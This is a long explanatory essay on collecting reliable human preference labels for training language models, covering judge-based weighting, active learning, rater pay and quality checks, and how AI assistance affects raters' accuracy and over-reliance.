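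That makes the quality of the judge crucial. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, but only after Horter and colleagues had checked it on 20 examples of each bias and reversed its scores for biases it tended to get backwards. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases for which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point on the four for which it was less than 55% accurate.

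Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores. Even when this lowered the judge's accuracy to 57%, the weights still favoured the correct answer on balance. But the researchers calculated this from the weights without training new models, and random noise is easier to handle than errors the judge shares with the raters. A judge that skims long reports or prefers a confident style, as the raters do, would give full weight to their wrong labels.

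In this study, people with an answer key checked the judge. A developer who has an answer key for some comparisons can do the same, but should also compare the method with using the judge's choices as labels, which Horter and colleagues didn't test. Where no correct answer exists, it is hard to say what the judge is detecting, and it may lower the weight of an unusual but sincere preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and defend the method by saying they apply it only to biases that psychologists have long studied.

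### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also try to get more from raters by choosing which comparisons to show them, which is called active learning. A common rule is to ask about the pairs whose outcome the reward model is least sure of. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a good case for a version of this rule. Suppose current estimates put the reward difference for one pair of responses between 0.5 and 3, and for another between −0.2 and 0.3. Zhao and Jun would collect the next label for the second pair, because the first estimate, though less precise, already shows which response is better. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones on existing preference datasets and synthetic data.

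Their argument assumes that one logistic model describes all labels, with equal attention to every pair. If attention (β) varies, the estimate for a pair can stay close to zero because raters can't see the difference. The program would then keep requesting labels for that pair, although each one adds very little information. By Xing's lower bound, three pairs with a β of 0.1 can require as many labels as 300 pairs with a β of 1. Xing also proves a more general limit, which depends on the total information that raters' attention provides and holds however the program chooses its questions.

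In *Asking Easy Questions*, a paper on robots, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) similarly objected that choosing the question with the most uncertain answer ignores how easily a person can answer it. Their robot chooses questions by expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's true reward. In simulations and a user study, the questions were easier and the robot learned faster.

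For example, suppose a program assigns equal probability to Δ being +3 or −3. Both labels are then equally likely, so the label has one bit of uncertainty. If β is 1, the rater will choose the better response 95% of the time, and the label gives about 0.72 bits of information about Δ. If β is 0.1, the rater will be right only 57% of the time, and the label gives about 0.016 bits. A rule based on uncertainty alone treats the two pairs as equally useful. A rule based on information gain ranks the first pair higher, but it requires knowing β for each pair, which again takes some comparisons with known answers.

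Experiments on language models don't settle the question, because they used AI models in place of raters. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) had a program pair the response it thought best with a second response. It chose the second for being strong, for having the most uncertain chance of winning, or by a mixture of the two rules. With 1,400 labels, the best mixture led to correct predictions for 59.7% of new labels, compared with 56.1% for random selection. With 3,500 labels, choosing strong responses gave 63.5%, choosing uncertain ones 58.7% and random selection 54.9%, but these figures come from a single run. Cercola and colleagues also note that an early RLHF method, which chose comparisons on which several reward models disagreed, made performance worse on some tasks.

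*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when training models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO. The active method picked prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then response pairs with a large estimated reward difference. It took about 20 times as long per round as random selection and didn't reliably lead to better responses, though it helped prevent one fragile model from losing general ability. Pairs with a large reward difference should be easier for people to judge, so this is some evidence against expecting much from easy pairs. But AI judges labelled every pair, so the study didn't test the main reason for choosing easier pairs, which is that people have limited attention.

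Developers could also find easier pairs by comparing responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this and shows that the reward differences are larger on average. If rewards vary as much between prompts as within each one, the typical difference grows by about 40%. Raters would then make fewer mistakes if β stayed fixed, but it might not. A rater comparing a poem with an explanation of tax law must understand two requests, and it is unclear what makes one of those answers better than the other.

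Always choosing easy pairs would leave out the errors that are hardest to see, and those may be the ones a developer most needs labels for. A developer could instead make the hard pairs easier. For example, if a long report might misstate a regulation, the developer could show raters two copies that differ only in that passage, and mark the place. Raters could then spend their time checking the regulation instead of searching for it. This works only for errors the developer already suspects, and the labels wouldn't show how raters weigh such an error against the rest of a report.

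## Do pay and checks make raters work harder?

A company that buys preference labels wants raters to read carefully, but it can't see their effort, only their answers. It often can't judge effort from the answers, because many comparisons have no correct answer to check them against. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues add that it is hard to judge any one rater from the finished model, since developers train it on labels from many people, often mixed with AI-generated data. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, in which the rater can save effort while someone else bears the consequences.

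### What each kind of pay rewards

Paying people per task rewards them for working quickly. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI systems. One study paid participants £3.75 for completing it, which its researchers put at £7.09 an hour, so they expected it to take about 32 minutes. Someone who finished in 16 minutes would have earned over £14 an hour. Across the 97 studies, researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they paid, though a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's advice. Only 47 of the papers described a bonus on top of base pay.

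Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but a rater who skims at a relaxed pace earns as much as one who reads. If the company then sets a target number of comparisons per hour, raters have to hurry again. A time limit has the same effect when the text is long. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters had time to read less than a sixth of the passage.

Companies can also stop giving work to raters who often disagree with a reviewer or with other raters. This discourages random clicking, but it gives a rater who disagrees a reason to guess what the others will say.

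### What higher pay buys

Early experiments with crowdworkers suggested that higher pay alone doesn't improve the quality of their work. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had people put photographs from a traffic camera in order. Higher pay led them to sort more sets of photographs, but not more accurately. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid. In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy improved work on tasks such as proofreading, where people find more errors if they spend more time.

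Even when a bonus works, it may be an expensive way to get better labels. In Dasaratha and He's experiment, people were right 69% of the time when a correct answer earned $1.25 and 63% of the time when it earned $0.05. The average bonus per answer was about 86 cents in the first group and 3 cents in the second. If three people from the second group judged the same grid independently, their majority would also be right 69% of the time, for less than 10 cents in bonuses. Base pay would narrow this gap, since three people would have to be paid instead of one. The calculation fails if the three make the same mistakes, and paying for closer reading may then be the only remedy.

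### Comparing raters with experts and with themselves

To pay for careful work, a company has to measure it. Liu and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. The company can have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the rater agrees with the expert, or it can show the rater some comparisons twice and count how often the answers match.

In their model, a rater treats a share s of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. Under either check, the chance of passing on one comparison is

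(1 + cs) / 2

where c measures how much the check reveals. A rater who always guesses passes half the time.

For repeated questions, c is 1 minus twice the chance that a careful rater changes their answer. For expert checks, c is the average over all pairs of

4(p − ½)(e − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful rater chooses response A and e is the chance that the expert does. If both are close to 50%, agreement reveals almost nothing about care.

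Suppose a company wants to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful on 80% of comparisons, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. The formula gives roughly these requirements:

| Check | c | Passes if always careful | Passes if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert; both choose the better response 95% of the time | 0.81 | 91% | 82% | 190 |
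| Expert; both choose the better response 73% of the time | 0.21 | 61% | 58% | 5,800 |
| Repeats; careful answers match 99% of the time | 0.98 | 99% | 89% | 60 |
| Repeats; careful answers match 68% of the time | 0.36 | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the errors of any expert check, including one based on the true preference probabilities. On three of their four datasets, it would take 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. They point out that if each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford this many expert labels could hire the experts as raters instead.

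They therefore recommend repeated questions, which don't require raters to share an expert's tastes. But the advantage depends on careful raters nearly always repeating their answers. They set c at 0.98 in their main contract calculations and report no variations below 0.80. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people gave the same answer only 68% of the time. If those people were always careful, c would be 0.36. If they were sometimes careless, c would be higher, but we can't tell which is true from the match rate alone.

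Liu and colleagues tested both checks without raters. They took preference probabilities from reward models or from scores already in the datasets, one of which contains ratings by GPT-4, and they simulated the repeated answers.

### What should the bonus depend on?

The less a check reveals (the lower c is), the larger the bonus needed to make careful work worthwhile. If the company pays a bonus of b multiplied by the share of checks passed, a rater who is always careful expects to earn bc/2 more than one who guesses. Suppose the rater values the effort of careful work on a batch at $10. Then b, the bonus for passing every check, must be at least $20/c, which is about $20 if c is 0.98 and $95 if c is 0.21.

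The company could lower the fixed pay to keep the average the same, but the rater's income would then depend much more on luck. Most people dislike that risk and want extra pay for taking it. In the model of Liu and colleagues, this extra pay is the main reason why the company does worse than it would if it could see the rater's effort. (A rater who cared only about average pay wouldn't need it, and in theory one check would be enough.)

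More checks reduce the role of luck, at a rate that depends on the contract. If the bonus rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the company's loss shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on this rate. If the company instead pays a single bonus for reaching a pass mark, the loss shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the loss to 25% of its previous size under the first contract and to about 44% under the second.

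The single bonus does worse because raters adjust their effort to it. With more checks, a rater can tell more precisely how much care it takes to pass, and has no reason to do much more. So some risk of missing the bonus remains even with many checks.

### A consistent rater who doesn't read

These results assume that a careless rater guesses. A rater who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time a pair comes up, and so earns the full bonus without reading anything. A careful rater who changes their mind about a close pair earns less. Paying for consistency could make the labels worse by giving tired raters a reason to switch from guessing to a biased rule.

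Swapping the two responses when a pair is repeated would catch a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who chooses by length. Raters may also recognise a repeated pair and remember what they chose. A longer gap between the two showings makes this less likely but gives honest raters more time to change their minds.

Comparison with an expert has the opposite weakness. Suppose the expert chooses A 90% of the time, while a rater with different values, reading just as carefully, chooses B 90% of the time. They will agree in only 18% of cases, compared with 50% if the rater guessed at random. A bonus for agreement would pay this rater more for guessing, and most of all for predicting the expert's choice. This is acceptable if B contains a factual error, but if the question is which of two poems is more moving, the company no longer learns the rater's own opinion, which it was paying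 for.

An expert check would detect a rater who simply picks the longer response only if the expert often prefers the shorter one. If the longer response is usually better, or the expert also favours length, this rater will score well.

### Questions with known answers

Companies can mix in comparisons whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue in a follow-up paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), that these questions should have clear answers and look like the others. Raters who can spot the golden questions can be careful on those alone.

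To find suitable pairs, they took the ones a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, who each judged which response was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions. These looked like any other pair for half the participants, while for the other half the prompt ended with an instruction to select a particular response, a common kind of attention check. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus half as large by getting both golden questions right.

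| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if both were right | Accuracy on the other seven, if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking golden questions identify good raters better than instructions do, but the evidence is weak. The gap in accuracy was 11 percentage points with ordinary pairs and 7 with instructions. With only 45 people per group answering seven questions each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The questions were also easy, chosen because a reward model clearly agreed with the recorded label. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the trial can't show whether it made anyone work harder.

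It does show that failing a check is poor evidence of random clicking, since the people who failed were right on more than 80% of the other questions. Those who failed an instructed check may even have read both responses. The instruction named one of the two at random, so a rater who missed it and correctly chose the safer response would fail some of the time. Raters wrongly taken for random clickers can lose work and pay. Liu and colleagues quote an anonymous post by a former worker at Outlier, a labelling platform, about people who "got kicked off and didn't get paid". The poster thought those people had cheated, but a company that relies on a few checks will also remove some who haven't.

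Two check questions are also too few to catch a rater who guesses. If each question has two possible answers, a guesser gets both right a quarter of the time, but gets ten right only about once in a thousand tries. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred questions, partly because workers can learn to recognise a small set.

Another drawback of choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most certain is that the better response may be obvious from the first line. Passing then doesn't show that a rater would have read a harder pair to the end. If the reward model has learned to favour length, the longer response may also have won in many of the chosen pairs, and a rater who always picks the longer response would pass those. A more demanding set would include pairs in which the shorter response is better and the longer one contains an error near the end, but someone would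 have to write or verify them by hand.

### Scoring raters against one another

A company can pay raters for matching one another's answers even when it doesn't know the correct answer. Economists have designed many such schemes, called peer prediction, which aim to make honest answers the most profitable.

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they agree. They can then earn the most by both always choosing the response on the left. Later schemes prevent this by subtracting the rate at which the two would agree by chance, estimated from their answers to other questions. If both always choose left, their actual and expected agreement are both 100%, so they earn nothing.

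This correction doesn't work against a shortcut that gives different answers for different pairs. Suppose the longer response is on the left half of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Two careful raters who each choose the better response 73% of the time will agree on 61% of pairs and score 0.11. Two raters who both pick the longer response will agree on every pair and score 0.50. They can do this without talking to each other, because both can see which response is longer.

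Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can see length and formatting at a glance. As long as such cues exist, no scheme that relies only on the students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading earns the highest reward, unless the designer knows in advance how careful judgements are distributed. According to Gao and colleagues, people answered honestly in some peer prediction experiments, but in another they coordinated on answers that carried no information.

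Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a scoring scheme specifically for comparisons, and mention preference labels for language models as one use. Suppose you choose A over B. One other rater compares C with B, and another compares A with C. You gain 2 points if they choose A over C and C over B, because together their answers place A above B. You lose 2 points if they choose B over C and C over A. Otherwise your score doesn't change.

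Chen and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing their answer if the others are honest. In their model, no other strategy shared by all raters pays more, but the only information each rater has about a pair is the result of their own comparison. The model leaves out cues like length, which also put the responses in a consistent order. If everyone picks the longer response, each rater gains 2 points whenever C's length falls between A's and B's, and never loses any. With lengths in random order, this averages two-thirds of a point. Perfectly accurate raters would earn the same, and careful raters who sometimes make mistakes would earn less. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on existing data about people's preferences for sushi and music, without paying anyone to read, and found that honest answers earned more than misreported ones.

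Gao and colleagues recommend having trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, check a random share of the work. Raters earn money for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on the checked items and a flat amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues show that replacing the flat amount with peer prediction increases the number of checks needed.

The earlier numbers show why. Suppose a rater earns $1 for matching a trusted evaluator, who is always right, on a checked comparison, and reading carefully takes effort worth 3 cents. A careful rater matches the evaluator 73% of the time, and a rater who judges by length does so 50% of the time. If the company pays a flat rate for unchecked comparisons, careful reading pays off when at least 13% of comparisons are checked. If it instead pays for unchecked comparisons by peer prediction, at $1 per point, raters who all judge by length earn 39 cents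 more on each one than raters who all read carefully. To make up for this, the company would have to check about 68% of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues report that the version with flat pay worked well over three years in a large class, but it depends on the trusted evaluators reading more carefully than the people they check. Even the expert lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study tended to choose the longer document. If evaluators like them supplied the trusted answers, a rater could earn the bonus by doing the same.

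## Does AI assistance save raters' attention or replace it?

A company can make careful reading easier for raters instead of paying them more for it. An AI assistant can look up sources for a claim, quote the relevant passage or point out a possible mistake. The rater still has to decide whether a quoted passage supports the claim. But if the assistant gives a verdict on which response is better, the rater can answer without reading anything.

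In the rational inattention model, quoting the passage lowers the information cost, κ. A verdict works like length in the earlier example, as a cue that takes no effort to follow and is often right. Suppose κ is 1 without help, both responses are equally likely to be better, and the rater knows how often the AI is right:

| Help | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
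|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Evidence that halves κ | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| A verdict that is right 60% of the time | 87% | 52% | 73% |
| A verdict that is right 80% of the time | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A rater shown the 60% verdict reads less and ends up no more accurate overall. When shown the 80% verdict, the rater stops reading and copies it every time. Overall accuracy rises, but the company could have got the same labels from the AI alone.

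### A fact-checking assistant, shown in nine ways

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared both kinds of help. Its raters gave factual judgements rather than preference labels, deciding whether single sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from responses that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific without selecting them for skill in fact-checking.

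The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it many times on each sentence, took the majority verdict and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help.

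People could add most on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, because its accuracy there was only 60.5%. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these and some easier sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. These are five of the ten conditions:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
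|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters did worse with the assistant than without it on sentences the assistant got wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. They also found over-reliance when raters saw the assistant's verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

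The theory predicts this pattern fairly well. If we set κ to match the accuracy of unassisted raters and assume that raters knew the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, raters who see its verdict should be 89% accurate when it is right and 33% accurate when it is wrong. The actual raters followed the verdict somewhat less than predicted, though they didn't know how accurate the assistant was, and the researchers had warned them several times that it could mislead.

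The benefit of showing quotes is less certain than the harm from showing verdicts. Only one of the nine forms of help beat working alone (p = 0.023). If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 19%. The evidence that raters over-relied on the full explanation and verdict is much stronger (p < 0.001).

Raters took longer with all nine forms of assistance than without help, and longest when they saw only search results. We can't tell how much of that time they spent reading the assistant's output and how much they spent checking the sentence.

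### Practice and bonuses

Jain and colleagues then repeated the version with quotes to collect more labels per sentence. When the assistant labelled the sentences it was confident about and the raters' majority decided the other 280, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the same split with unassisted raters. However, the unassisted labels came from the first round, and many raters had practised since then. In a later round that tested both conditions at the same time, accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without. The 2-point gain may therefore have come mostly from practice, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible cause.

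The practised raters got 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences right without help. When they saw all of the assistant's output, including its verdict and confidence score, their accuracy fell to 70.0%. A company that tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after those raters become practised and it starts to make their labels worse.

Three more trials offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. With the bonus, accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9% without help and fell from 73.3% to 72.4% with quotes, but neither change was significant. The benefit of showing quotes shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

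The bonus did seem to help with harder items. On sentences the assistant got wrong, which were also harder for people, unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1%. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of many comparisons.

The raters worked more slowly for the bonus, so they evidently noticed it. But it may have been a weak incentive, because most raters would miss it. Over 14 sentences, about an hour's work, a rater with 70% accuracy would reach the 80% mark about 16% of the time, and one with 75% accuracy about 28% of the time. An earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay did reduce over-reliance, so these trials don't settle whether a better-designed bonus would work.

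### Why a better assistant gets less checking

As an assistant improves, raters have less to gain from checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends their argument to a wider range of payment rules.

Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability p, and a rater who checks its answer catches an error with probability q. If the company pays R for each correct label, checking earns the rater an extra Rpq on average. It is worthwhile only if this covers the effort of checking, c, so the company has to pay at least

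R = c / (pq)

If checking takes effort worth 4 cents and catches 80% of errors, the required pay is:

| How often the assistant is wrong | Pay needed per correct label | Average earned by accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| 5% | $1 | $0.95 |
| 1% | $5 | $4.95 |
| 0.1% | $50 | $49.95 |

Almost all of this money pays for answers the assistant already had right. Paying raters to agree with one another doesn't help, because raters who all accept the assistant's answers always agree.

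Yin and colleagues also prove that pay must rise without limit under any rule based only on how many labels are correct, though possibly much more slowly than in the table. Their proof assumes one fixed rule must work at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate can spend less by paying for whole batches. Suppose the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and the company checks 100 labels from a batch of 1,000 and pays only if all 100 are correct. A rater who checks everything passes 82% of the time, and one who checks nothing passes 37% of the time. A bonus of about $90 then covers the $40 of effort, whereas paying $5 per correct label would cost nearly $5,000.

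This is still risky for the rater, who can check all 1,000 answers and earn nothing. The company also has to check more labels as the assistant improves, about 1,000 per batch if the error rate falls to 0.1%. So good assistants make checking harder to pay for, but the problem is smaller than the table shows for companies that can pay by the batch.

### Planting the assistant's mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose making the assistant deliberately wrong on a small share of items and paying raters a bonus for correcting those errors. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $1 per correction makes the 4 cents of effort worthwhile, because the expected bonus is 4 cents per item however rarely the assistant makes mistakes of its own.

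The company must already know the right answer to each planted item, so it learns nothing new from labels on those items. It can plant errors by altering the assistant's output or by reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes look more natural, but a good assistant makes few of them. As with golden questions, the scheme fails if raters can recognise the planted items, but partly recognising them is less serious. If raters think an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being planted instead of 5%, the bonus has to rise to $1.25.

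Another problem arises when raters compare two responses, because they can collect every bonus without reading by always choosing the response the assistant didn't recommend. The model leaves this out because it assumes that raters either find an error or accept the assistant's answer. To prevent this, the company would also have to pay for correct answers on some items where it knows the assistant is right. If it uses equal numbers of these items and planted errors, and pays $1 for each correct answer, always agreeing and always disagreeing with the assistant both earn 5 cents per item on average. A careful rater who catches 80% of the planted errors and makes no false corrections earns 9 cents, just enough to cover the extra effort. This doubles the number of items with known answers and more than doubles the expected bonus.

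The evidence for the scheme comes entirely from simulations. Yin and colleagues used data on political opinions and proteins, with simulated raters who responded to pay as the model assumes. The scheme reduced the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 70% to 80%. It still beat the alternatives when simulated raters responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected. The DeepMind trials are a reason for caution, because a bonus didn't stop people in those trials from following wrong verdicts.

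### Accepting a number or correcting it

A larger experiment shows how the answer form can discourage corrections. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Prolific workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each table had a correct answer, and the task did not involve preferences. Participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and said whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

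Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra work led the second group to reject fewer figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. This group was slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, but only because it rejected fewer correct figures, and the difference in accuracy disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for participants' characteristics. A preference form could likewise make raters less likely to reject an AI's choice if they had to write a reason only when they disagreed with it.

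Half of the participants could also earn £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. More effort doesn't help much if a person doesn't know the rule. The bonus was also small, and most people had little chance of getting it.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had taken a survey a week earlier, people who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so the result isn't a reason for companies to hire them. If a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more errors than another rater but wrongly rejects 5 points more correct answers, the sceptic's accuracy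 is 3.6 points higher when four in seven figures are wrong. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, it is 4.3 points lower.

### Criticisms of a response

An assistant can also write criticisms and leave the verdict to the rater. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI reported that people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it didn't do better than CriticGPT alone. Critic models that report more problems also tend to report more that don't exist.

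A criticism saves effort mainly by showing the rater where to look. Checking a claim about one line of a program is much easier than searching the whole program for a mistake. But raters may stop looking elsewhere and miss any mistakes the criticism doesn't mention. When raters compare two responses, criticising only one would also push them towards the other, much as a verdict would.

The DeepMind raters who saw two opposing arguments, a format that might prevent this, did no better than those without help. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained their assistant to argue both sides, and this version showed raters twice as much text as the next longest version. They report that in other research, debate between AI systems helped people only when the systems had information that the people lacked.

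A critique can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, but we would expect closer scores if the critique anchored everyone's judgement. A majority vote would then correct fewer errors.

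### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters can also use AI without the company's knowledge. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using them to answer open-ended questions. Writing an answer takes more effort than choosing between two responses, so we can't infer from these figures how often raters use chatbots for preference labels.

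Some researchers try to prevent or detect raters' use of AI. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared pairs of literary excerpts and explained their choices. The researchers used an AI detector to exclude anyone who had written their explanations with AI. This wouldn't catch a reader who asked a chatbot which excerpt was better and then wrote the explanation unaided. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of people and models classifying texts, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, but participants could still have photographed the screen.

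Raters who copy a chatbot's answers may even do better than other raters on the usual checks, because the chatbot will probably get questions with obvious answers right. The company then pays for a human label but gets an AI label from a model it didn't choose.

### Labels without raters

A company can instead buy AI labels openly. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT could annotate text for a thirtieth of what Mechanical Turk workers charged, and *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites a twentyfold saving with GPT-3.5. Both figures come from older models and classification tasks, which usually take less work than checking a long response.

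How much money AI assistance saves depends on how much checking the AI does. Beck and colleagues paid people £1.95 for ten tables, or about 25 US cents per table. If a model costs $5 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per table, it would cost 1 cent per table. The DeepMind assistant ran 50 times per sentence, which would cost $1.25 at the same price and 5,000 tokens per run. The raters in that study judged about 14 sentences an hour, so at $15 an hour each human judgement would cost $1.07. Thorough AI checking could therefore cost about as much as a person, though a company might need fewer runs.

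For some tasks, AI labels are already more reliable than crowdworkers' labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models agreed with the original human coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the original coders less often. But the models' agreement with people was lower on tasks where people also disagreed with one another. Matching the human coders doesn't show that either group labels difficult texts correctly.

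AI labels can contain some of the same errors as human labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which models relied on surface cues and missed deeper context, much as hurried raters do, and evidence that small changes in a prompt can change a model's labels. If a model has also learned raters' preference for longer responses, replacing the raters with it lowers labelling costs but keeps the bias.

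The DeepMind results give a rough idea of how much human and AI errors overlap. On the 280 hard sentences, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters and the assistant tended to fail on the same sentences, but raters were still right on most of the sentences the assistant got wrong. This test isn't possible for questions of taste, where an AI label is only a prediction that the developer needs readers to check.

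Letting the assistant label the sentences it was confident about saved far more attention than giving raters any form of help, because raters had to judge only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so it might work less well on new ones. When unassisted raters judged the 280 sentences, about 205 errors remained in the full set, around 125 of them in sentences that the assistant had labelled and no rater had checked.
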